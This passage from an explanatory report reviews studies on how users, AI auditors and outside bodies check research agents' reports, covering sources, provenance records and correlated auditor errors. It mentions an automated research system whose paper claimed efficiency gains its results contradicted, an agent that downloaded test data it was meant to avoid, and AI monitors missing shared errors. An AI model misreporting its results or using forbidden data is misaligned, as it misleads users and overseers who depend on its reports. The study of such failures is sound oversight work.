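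A low click rate is not always a problem. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to open a source. A person who has waited several minutes for a research report on a medical question may be much more willing to check its sources, but none of these studies measured that.

### What chat records can and cannot show

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges, each consisting of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. They drew the exchanges from two public collections, one of chats that users had shared and one of chats that users had agreed to make available for research.

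In 368,644 of these exchanges, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. About a third of those answers (31.9%) appealed to authority with phrases such as "research shows" or "experts agree", but only 1.33% included a web address. An answer can therefore sound well sourced without linking to a source.

Both figures are uncertain. A program found the appeals to authority by matching phrases, and in a small check only 67% of its matches were correct. Applying that rate would reduce the 31.9% figure to about 21%, but the program may also have missed other appeals. Links may be undercounted because exported chats do not always keep the links users saw. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in the data contain an explicit web address, even though the product is built around cited answers.

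Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' replies. A reply counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation, and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Checking and challenging replies together made up 28.7% of the replies to checkable claims. The rest counted as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without questioning the answer.

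The records cannot show whether people checked an answer elsewhere, because an exported chat contains messages but not clicks on sources or visits to other websites. In the sleep example, very different behaviour could leave the same record:

| What the user does | What the exported chat shows |
|---|---|
| Believes the answer and asks about the dose | Accepting |
| Opens a cited study, finds that it supports the claim and asks about the dose | Accepting |
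| Opens a study, finds a mistake and corrects the assistant | Challenging |
| Opens a study, finds a mistake and leaves | No reply, so the exchange is not in the analysis |

The 28.7% therefore doesn't measure how often people check answers. Some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it carefully, and some who challenged one may have relied on a mistaken belief. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" also counts as checking, although it gives the user no independent evidence.

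Users were more likely to check or challenge an answer in their reply when it included a web address. Links might encourage people to question an answer, but users may also get more links when they ask about disputed topics or have already demanded evidence. As with clicks, some people question answers far more than others do. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users checked or challenged at least 71% of the answers to which they gave a relevant reply.

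### Accepting and rejecting answers correctly

Kim and colleagues' online experiment is the main evidence that sources can help people reject wrong answers. Participants answered eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an AI system's answer, which came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The system was right half the time, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was.

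The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. Agreeing with a wrong answer is called overreliance. The last two rows, calculated from the first two, show how many decisions would be correct if the AI were right 50% or 90% of the time and people behaved the same way.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
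| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Adding sources to a bare answer reduced overreliance by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right answers by 6 points. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. A research agent's report always contains an explanation, so the closest comparison is between the second and fourth columns, which both include explanations. Sources reduced overreliance by only about 6 points in that comparison, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

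When the AI is right half the time, people make correct decisions most often if they see only its sources. Once it is right more than about 57% of the time, they do better with both sources and an explanation, because an explanation helps them accept right answers, and this matters more as wrong answers become rarer.

The high rates of overreliance may not be typical. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. People who know more about a subject would probably reject more of the AI's mistakes.

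This experiment also helps explain how sources can raise trust without making people accept more mistakes. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, but fewer participants agreed with the answer. Li and Aral measured similar ratings, not whether people made correct decisions, so their results do not contradict the drop in overreliance.

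Opening a source went with better decisions:

| Share of participants' decisions that were correct | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with, yet they still accepted the AI's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong. Participants also took longer when they opened a source, averaging 2.1 minutes per question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they saw sources but opened none.

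Opening sources seems to explain only part of the benefit of showing them. When the AI was wrong, people opened a source only a quarter of the time, and those cases account for a little over half of the improvement over showing no sources. The rest came from people who saw links but did not open them, though their 4.7-point improvement could be due to chance.

The benefit also depends on what people find when they open a source. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that mostly gave accurate information, so participants who read them could often discover that the AI was wrong. Research agents, however, often cite pages that do not support their claims. Sohn, Hong and Park's pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, had only six participants. Those who opened a source accepted 58% of answers when the source matched the answer and 16% when it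 was unrelated. People who open a source may therefore notice when it is obviously irrelevant.

A one-sided selection of studies, like the one in the sleep example, is much harder to notice, and opening the cited studies might only make a reader more confident in the report's conclusion.

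## Does more detail help people catch errors, and what effort does it cost?

There is no good evidence yet that a more detailed display helps people catch more errors in a research report. In the closest test, researchers trusted an AI less when they could see which of its claims had support, but they didn't edit its text any more than before. People seem to check more when checking is quick, so showing shorter evidence may help more than showing more of it. But a short display can leave out the caveat that would reveal a mistake.

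### A display for every claim

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of showing 26 researchers at NASA the evidence for a chatbot's answers. The ordinary display linked sentences in the answers to the matching text in four papers about Mars exploration. The detailed display, also called PaperTrail, split both the answer and the papers into single claims and matched them. It showed claims from the papers in blue-green if the answer included them and in red if it left them out. A bar showed the share of relevant claims that the answer covered.

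In the sleep example, PaperTrail could list the unfavourable study's result in red, which ordinary citations cannot do. But it works only from documents it already has, so it would still miss the nine studies that the agent's searches never returned.

Each participant did two editing tasks, one with each display. In the first, they edited a roughly 300-word AI-written comparison of the four papers. In the second, they edited an AI-written defence of one paper against critical reviewers. They could ask the chatbot questions about the papers as they worked.

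| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Unlikely (p = 0.015) |
| Confidence in their edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | Yes |
| Reliance (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Unlikely (p = 0.026) |
| Workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | Yes |
| Clicks on the evidence | 8.3 | 12.5 | Yes |

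Nobody judged the quality of the edited texts, so the study can't show whether anyone caught a mistake or whether the lower trust was deserved.

Annoyance with the display may also explain some of the fall in trust. The trust questions were about the AI, but people who found a display hard to use also tended to trust the AI less (a correlation of about 0.7 with both displays). Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have separated their opinion of the AI from their opinion of the display.

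### Why didn't people edit more?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning to use PaperTrail took attention away from the writing. They also suggest that some participants may have left the text unchanged because they trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, or that PaperTrail raised some participants' trust and lowered that of others.

Time pressure was a problem. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages each. More than half of the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them rely on the AI more. Prewritten questions had no delay, but each new question took about 90 seconds to answer, so the four that people typically asked could take six minutes. But the suggested time was the same with both displays, so time pressure can explain the result only if it kept people from acting on what PaperTrail showed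 them.

The detailed display may take more effort to read in full, despite the equal workload scores. People with 20 minutes may work equally hard with either display and leave more of the detailed one unread.

The measure of reliance is a bigger weakness. It removes common words such as "the" and then compares the draft with the edited text:

Reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

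If 150 words of the sleep report remain after this step, a reader who changes "improves sleep" to "does not improve sleep" scores 0.99, even though that edit may have fixed the most important error in the report. A reader who replaces half the words with synonyms scores 0.50 without fixing anything. Someone who never checked the text also gets the same score as someone who checked it and found nothing wrong. For example, one participant made no edits but did question the chatbot to verify its answers.

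PaperTrail also annotated the chatbot's answers rather than the draft participants were editing. To find a mistake in the draft, a participant had to ask the right question, study the annotated answer and return to the draft. Marking the draft itself might well have affected their editing more.

With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate change. The researchers excluded another 12 people who finished it, some because they had rushed through without using the displays. Excluding people who rushed is reasonable for testing what the display does when people use it, but many ordinary users would probably rush too.

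### When is a check worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that accepting bad advice is often a choice about effort. People weigh the cost of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In a simple version of this theory, a person checks a claim if:

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from believing it > effort of checking

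The table measures both the loss and the effort in minutes of the reader's time.

| Invented example | Claim is wrong | Check reveals it | Loss | Value of checking | Effort | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the paper | 10% | 50% | 60 | 3 | 6 | No |
| Open the paper, with less trust in the AI | 15% | 50% | 60 | 4.5 | 6 | No |
| Read a short passage from it | 10% | 30% | 60 | 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
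| Open the paper before a medical decision | 10% | 50% | 600 | 30 | 6 | Yes |

The second row may explain the PaperTrail result. Lower trust makes a check more valuable, but people don't change their behaviour until the value exceeds the effort. Missing an error also had few consequences for PaperTrail's participants, because they were unpaid volunteers editing text about other people's papers. In the third row, the short passage reveals fewer errors than the full paper would, but the reader is willing to read it.

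Vasconcelos and colleagues had earlier tested the theory with mazes, so their results are evidence about people rather than research agents. In the first experiment, 340 participants decided which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Half of the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

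The highlighted route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit in the largest mazes, but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, so the theory was only partly right about when an explanation would be worth using.

Their later experiments support the rest of the theory. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money.

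A highlighted route through a maze is much easier to check than a research report, because anyone who follows a wrong route will reach a wall. A reader who checks a passage from a favourable sleep study can't tell from it that the agent dropped an unfavourable one.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation or give their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which steps like these reduced agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company may lose users by adding a step that improves their decisions.

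### Labels and confidence ratings

A label takes almost no effort to read, but it may not help people much. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of label on 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI chatbots. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Depending on the group, the answer came with a confidence rating, source icons, source icons plus a sentence about confidence, or no label.

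People who saw a confidence cue rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale and wrong answers 3.62. They also rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The researchers had varied confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so the cue carried no information about accuracy, yet it affected ratings as much as correctness did. A poorly calibrated label could therefore cancel out what little people notice for themselves.

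The type of label mattered little, and ratings with a label were often no different from ratings without one. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a detectable effect on trust. However, trust fell especially sharply when an answer given with high confidence turned out to be wrong.

This experiment measured first impressions. Participants could not open a source and had no decision to make, so the experiment does not show whether labels lead people to check more or less.

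The same study includes eight interviews that suggest labels could discourage checking. Most interviewees preferred a percentage to a word, but they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check again. Readers could easily misread a reliability score for a source in the same way.

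In the study's survey of 1,000 chatbot users, about 95% said they verified answers at least sometimes, and 14 people said they always did. Respondents probably overstated how often they verify, since people rarely click the sources in Google's AI summaries.

The credibility labels that search engines already attach to some results, such as "Highly Cited", face a similar problem. Elsweiler (2026), in *From Tool to Teacher*, points out that such a label works only if users notice it, understand it and act on it. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, the label would affect one user in eight. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how many users complete the steps.

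### Four ways to show less

A research agent could reduce the effort of checking by showing less at first. Each way of doing so hides something different.

| Display | What the reader of the sleep report sees first | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Detail on request | The claim and the name of its source | Everything else, from readers who don't click |
| Only the conflicts | The unfavourable study that contradicts the report | Claims that no source supports or contradicts |
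| Claims ranked by importance | The claim that the supplement works | Errors in claims near the bottom |
| Short evidence passages | The sentence that gives the study's result | Caveats elsewhere in the paper |

The evidence is most encouraging for detail that users can open on request. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims. The system was wrong on half of them. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third received neither.

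| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Accepted the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

All but three people opened some evidence, which is far more checking than in the studies where people had to follow links to other websites. Convenience probably explains part of the difference, but these participants were also doing a paid task designed around checking. Sessions averaged 30 minutes for eight claims. At three minutes per claim, checking a research report with 40 claims would take two hours.

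People who received an explanation opened less evidence than those who didn't, but were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In each group, people accepted right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. A good explanation may therefore save some reading without a large loss of accuracy.

The low acceptance of wrong verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any. In real life, that choice takes effort. Every group also had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped.

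The first layer of a display can also mislead. Participants accepted 63% of verdicts when the AI showed high certainty and 47% when it showed low certainty, although the researchers had balanced certainty across right and wrong verdicts. The display also left out source names, and some participants then guessed a document's reliability from its style, taking statistics as a good sign. Keeping the source's name in the first layer would at least give readers a better basis for judging reliability.

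Showing details in layers does not guarantee a simple display. PaperTrail was also meant to let people start with an overview and open the details as needed, but participants still found it cluttered on a laptop, with windows that showed "only a line or two at a time".

None of these experiments tested showing people only the conflicts in the evidence. The closest test was in the fact-checking experiment, where one group received explanations of the AI's uncertainty that pointed out where the evidence agreed or disagreed. This group accepted the fewest wrong verdicts, but the differences between groups could be due to chance, and some participants found the explanations confusing.

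For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The evidence included a headline saying that a professor had *not* said this. The explanation counted the whole headline as evidence against the claim and part of the same headline as evidence for it. A display built on such comparisons would show readers conflicts that do not exist.

PaperTrail could also miss real omissions. In tests on two collections of scientific text, its method for extracting claims found 62% and 88% of the claims on the reference lists of claims. If PaperTrail fails to extract a contradictory result from a paper, it cannot show that result as an omission.

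Ranking claims by importance follows from the theory about effort, but none of these experiments tested it. At six minutes per claim, checking 40 claims would take four hours, while checking only the five most important would take half an hour. The agent could rank each claim by the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the loss if it is. But if the agent were overconfident about a claim, it would put that claim near the bottom, where few readers would look. Ranking claims by how much the conclusion depends on them would avoid that problem, though measuring this reliably may require many reruns.

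Users in one very small study liked short evidence passages. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a system that looks for a small part of a document from which the model gives the same answer as it did from the whole. BLIP first discards large blocks of text, then removes sentences until removing any remaining one would change the answer. With the recommended settings, the passages averaged about 3% to 11% of the document, and finding one cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question.

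Eight people compared these passages with text retrieved by an ordinary search method, rating how well each passage supported the model's answer. The comparison covered four documents, including a police report and a scientific paper.

| | BLIP | Retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.75 | 3.1 |
| Passages with the right amount of information | 82% | 21% |

Participants given no passage typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches to find the relevant text. BLIP would presumably save much of that work, but Lin and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers people caught with each method. They based their figures for "human review effort" on passage length and whether the passages reproduce the answer, not on timing people as they read.

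They call a passage "verifiable" if the same model gives the same answer when given only that passage. If the model misread the document, it may misread the passage in the same way. A model that can answer without the document could also give the same answer when the passage does not support it.

Removing every unnecessary sentence can also make a mistake harder to spot. Suppose a study of a sleep supplement reports that people fell asleep 8 minutes faster, and a later paragraph adds that the benefit disappeared after a week. If the agent ignored that paragraph when it concluded that the supplement works, BLIP would cut it because removing it would not change the answer. The reader would see a short, accurate passage that seems to settle the question. The agent could instead search separately for the strongest evidence against its claim and show that beside the passage, although this would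 add a little reading.

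## Who should do the checking, and what record do they need?

Users are best placed to check the few claims that matter most to their decisions. Another AI model can go through an agent's whole record, and an outside body can measure how often the agent makes mistakes. AI auditors find far more errors with a well-organized record than with the report alone, but they may make the same mistakes as the models they check.

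| | User | Another AI model | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The report, the cited pages and anything else the product shows | Any record that the user or company supplies, plus the web | Many reports, plus full logs if the company shares them |
| Errors they are suited to catch | Claims that don't fit the user's question or knowledge | Claims that conflict with the record | Frequent errors and patterns across reports |
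| Errors they may miss | Omitted evidence and errors in unchecked claims | Errors that the writing model would also make | A rare error in one person's report |

### How much can a person check?

Checking a whole research run takes a person hours. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists in language technology each checked 20 runs, which averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims. One specialist needed 25 to 50 hours to check all 20, or roughly 75 to 150 minutes per run. They had the webpages in front of them and spent 10 to 20 seconds on each item. Huang and colleagues found that checking a single difficult claim against the wider literature can take hours, and that people's attention fades over long sessions.

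The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study became more accurate when they reviewed AI models' verdicts. The table covers the 143 test claims in the first round of review, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Expert's first verdict | AI's verdict | Claims | Expert right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
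| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts were right on 87 claims before the review and 115 after it, while the AI alone was right on 104. They usually kept their own verdict when the AI was wrong, and usually changed it when the AI was right. But when both were wrong, the experts corrected none of their verdicts.

Reviewing only the disagreements also saves work. The number of claims that needed an expert's attention fell from 621 at the start to 182 in the last of three review rounds. But skipping some of the disagreements lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if experts had reviewed only a random share of the disagreements in each round. Final accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter reviewed, 89.5% with three-quarters, and 90.9% with all of them.

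### A record that links claims to evidence

A provenance record links each claim in a report to the passages for and against it. Rasheed and colleagues propose storing it as a graph with three kinds of node:

- **Source nodes** hold a page's address, an extract and the time the agent retrieved it.
- **Reasoning nodes** hold an inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the name of the model that made it.
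- **Claim nodes** hold a statement and its place in the report.

In the sleep example, four source nodes might lead to the reasoning node "four trials found that people fell asleep faster", which leads to the claim "the supplement improves sleep". Each link is labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite". A "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1.

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures for such a record and illustrate them with the question of whether retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers, makes long answers more accurate. In the example, an agent finds four sources and writes three claims: that RAG is 14–18% more accurate, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the improvement holds across model sizes and subjects. The table gives scores for a version of the agent that goes straight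 from sources to claims.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations with a support strength above 0.5 ÷ all citations | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts reported ÷ all conflicts | 0/2 = 0 |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim | Not measured |

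These definitions follow the paper's figure. The text explains the 0.25 as one of four claims, but the example has only three. A second version of the agent, with explicit reasoning nodes, scores 1.0 on the first three measures. This single illustration doesn't show how much real agents would improve.

Rasheed and colleagues report no measurements of how long people take to check a claim, although their definition of an auditable agent depends on it. They suggest counting the steps and sources behind the claim instead. This count could be misleading, since one link to a 60-page report may take longer to check than four links to short abstracts.

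The scores also depend on which sources the record includes. If the sleep agent records only the four studies it cited, it can score 1.0 for coverage and soundness and have no conflicts to report. If it records all six studies it opened, the unfavourable one conflicts with each of the five favourable ones. The agent reported none of these conflicts, so it scores 0 for contradiction transparency. The record therefore needs to include the sources an agent read but didn't cite.

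### Are plain logs enough?

Rasheed and colleagues argue that they are not. Their main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system that tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time, but its paper claimed better efficiency because accuracy had improved. Outside evaluators spent hours reading the code and logs to work out what had gone wrong. A record that linked the goal, the measurements and the claim would probably have made the conflict easier to find.

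But a model also writes the reasoning nodes, and they may not describe how it reached its conclusion. Rasheed and colleagues themselves say that a model makes its inferences through internal calculations that disappear once it has produced the text. Asking the model to write a reasoning node doesn't recover those calculations, and the experiment with inserted reasoning showed that such explanations can be unreliable.

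A reasoning node is still useful as an argument even if the agent wrote its conclusion first, because a reader can check whether "four trials found that people fell asleep faster" follows from the four extracts. The extracts and retrieval times are more trustworthy, because ordinary software can copy them without using the model. The strength of each "supports" link needs an independent check, since a model that rates its own links leniently could raise its soundness score.

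Plain logs also help more than this criticism suggests. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave an AI auditor papers from two systems that run machine-learning experiments and write up the results. The auditor looked for four flaws, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their test results. Each flaw was present in half of the papers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

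| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed papers caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound papers wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing until it had the logs and code. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, and a research agent that only reads and writes may have no code to inspect. The false alarms would also be a problem. If only 10 of 100 papers had a flaw, this auditor would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 sound papers, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false.

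### Does the organization of the record matter?

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI auditors find more errors in some systems' records than in others. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system for computational research that saves each step with its results, code history and a readable summary. The researchers compared its record with those of Kosmos, another AI research system, and a general coding agent. All three had worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies.

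1. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report.
2. They altered 25 of the 50, for example by inflating a number or removing a caveat. They did this five times with different selections.
3. An AI auditor received the claims and the system's record, and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored the auditors with F1, which combines the share of altered claims that the auditor caught with the share of flagged claims that were altered. An auditor that catches 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flags one unaltered claim scores 0.96.

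With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, DiscoveryAgent's record scored 0.965 on average, and those of Kosmos and the coding agent scored lower. When the auditor had only the report, the scores were 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent.

Auditors missed some errors even though the full record contained the evidence:

| Altered claim | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
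|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In another file that the summary pointed to |
| Kosmos: confusion between two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Inside a notebook, not in the main results table |
| Coding agent: scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from different versions |
| Coding agent: warning about reused validation data removed | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

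This supports Rasheed and colleagues' view that a log can contain the evidence without making it easy to find. But DiscoveryAgent's record is a well-organized log rather than a graph of claims, so the result doesn't show that an auditor needs labelled links.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers altered the claims after the research had ended, which left the correct version in the record. If an agent misreads a study and repeats the mistake in every later step, its record will match the false claim, and the auditor would have to open the study to find the error.

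Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find errors in a paper containing 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and code but no AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had the full record and an AI auditor, and found an average of 3.5, which still left about 90% undetected. The groups were very small, and the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the record and how much from the AI.

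An AI auditor also helped find a mistake that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and the auditor traced the download to a particular round of work. The researchers then resumed from an earlier checkpoint with stronger controls. A graph of claims and sources might not have revealed the download, so it is useful to keep a full activity log as well.

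### Auditors that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer, as Rasheed and colleagues point out, so it mainly checks whether the report is consistent. A reviewer given only the sleep agent's four favourable studies would probably approve the report.

Using a different model as the checker may not solve the problem, because it may make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main test, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. The correlation between their errors was 0.56.

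Suppose a writer and an auditor are each wrong about 8% of claims, with the same correlation between their errors:

chance that both are wrong = 0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

The auditor would then miss 60% of the writer's errors (4.8 ÷ 8), compared with 8% if their errors were independent. The real figure for citations could be much lower, because checking a claim against its source is easier than choosing between two answers.

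Adding more auditors helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would give an average vote as precise as that of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

For the three leading models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4. For ten judges built from smaller open models, with a correlation of 0.21, it is about 3.5.

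*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. But in Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different companies shared errors about as often as Google's models did with one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, though some of these apparent errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters.

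Smaller open models shared few errors with the leading ones but were less accurate. On the main test, adding five of them to six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best models alone reached 93.3%.

Giving the auditor different evidence may be more useful. Like Huang and colleagues' checker, the fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) runs its own searches. It labels each statement, cited or not, as right, wrong or unknown.

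Anyone who relies on an AI auditor should also test it with known errors. These should include mistakes the writing model made, because errors a person invents may be easier to spot.

### How many citations should someone check?

Suppose 4 of a report's 40 citations are wrong and a user checks 10 at random. The user misses all four only if they are all among the 30 unchecked citations:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 = 0.30

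The chance of finding at least one wrong citation is therefore 70%. The table shows how this changes with the number of citations checked and the number that are wrong.

| Citations checked, out of 40 | Chance of finding an error if 4 are wrong | Chance if 1 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |

These figures assume that the user recognizes every wrong citation they check. If they recognize only 60%, the chance of finding at least one of the four by checking 10 falls from 70% to about 49%. Finding one error still leaves the others in the report, but it is a good reason to check more citations.

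A user should start with the claims that matter most, because random checks are a poor way to find the one error that would reverse a conclusion. An auditor who wants to estimate the share of errors in the whole report also needs a random sample.

### What can an outside body add?

An outside body can combine small samples from many reports. If it checks 10 random citations in each of 100 reports and finds that 10% are wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, assuming the errors are independent. But errors in the same report often have a common cause, such as one misread study. If the correlation between errors in the same report is 0.2, the margin grows to about 3 points. Spreading the same 1,000 checks over more reports would reduce it.

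Ignoring such correlations can make a comparison between two systems look more certain than it is. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, treating every judge's vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair of answers counted as a single observation.

Outside audits of AI assistants already exist. In a 2025 study of news questions, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC found significant problems in 45% of the answers they tested and sourcing problems in 31%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are old and don't cover long research reports. Human reviewers can look for problems that a check of individual facts would miss. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes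 chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

To see what an agent read and left out, the outside body needs the activity log, the text of each page as the agent received it, and any messages between subagents. It also needs to be able to rerun the agent with changed sources, to test how they influence its output, and with a fixed pool of documents, to test how its search selects sources. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with AI-generated papers, and a buyer or regulator could ask for similar records from a research agent.

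The outside body should choose the reports itself, at random and after the agent has finished them. Otherwise the company could leave out its failures or prepare its agent for the questions in advance. Since reports and logs can contain private information, users may have to agree to share theirs, and those who do may not be typical. The body could also write its own questions and run them through ordinary accounts, then ask the company for the matching logs.

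## Should users be given everything the agent knows about its sources?

Users have a good claim to know which sources a conclusion depends on and why the agent trusted them, but the agent doesn't need to show them everything it knows about those sources. Most objections to disclosure apply to showing every user all the details by default. They are usually weaker when users see the details only on request, and weaker still when only auditors see them, but limiting access to auditors also removes most of the benefit to users.

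### How can a novice judge an expert?

A reader of the sleep report usually can't tell whether a trial's statistics are sound. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice in this position can still have good reasons to trust one expert over another. He thinks this is possible but often difficult, and discusses five kinds of evidence a novice could use.

| Goldman's evidence | In the sleep example | How it can mislead |
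|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | How researchers answer their critics | A polished answer can be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Whether other teams report the same result | The teams may rely on the same data |
| Ratings and credentials | The researchers' qualifications | A whole field can share a bias |
| Interests and biases | Who paid for each trial | A company can fund a sound trial |
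| Track record | Whether the team's earlier findings held up | Nobody may have tested them |

Goldman wrote about human experts, but his account supports an argument for disclosure by research agents:

1. A novice who can't assess a claim directly can still have good reasons to trust one source over another.
2. Those reasons come from evidence about the sources, such as their interests and independence.
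3. Research agents often have this evidence but leave it out of their reports.
4. Showing it would therefore help users decide which sources to trust.

The philosopher John Hardwig would question the first premise. According to Goldman, Hardwig thinks a layperson's trust in an expert is blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. For example, a reader who can't follow a trial's statistics can still learn that two independent teams checked them.

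The third premise is only sometimes true. An agent that works from short extracts may not know who funded a trial and would have to do more research to find out.

Goldman also shows when a second source's agreement is worth something. It depends on this ratio:

value of agreement = chance that the second source agrees with the first if the claim is true / chance that it agrees if the claim is false

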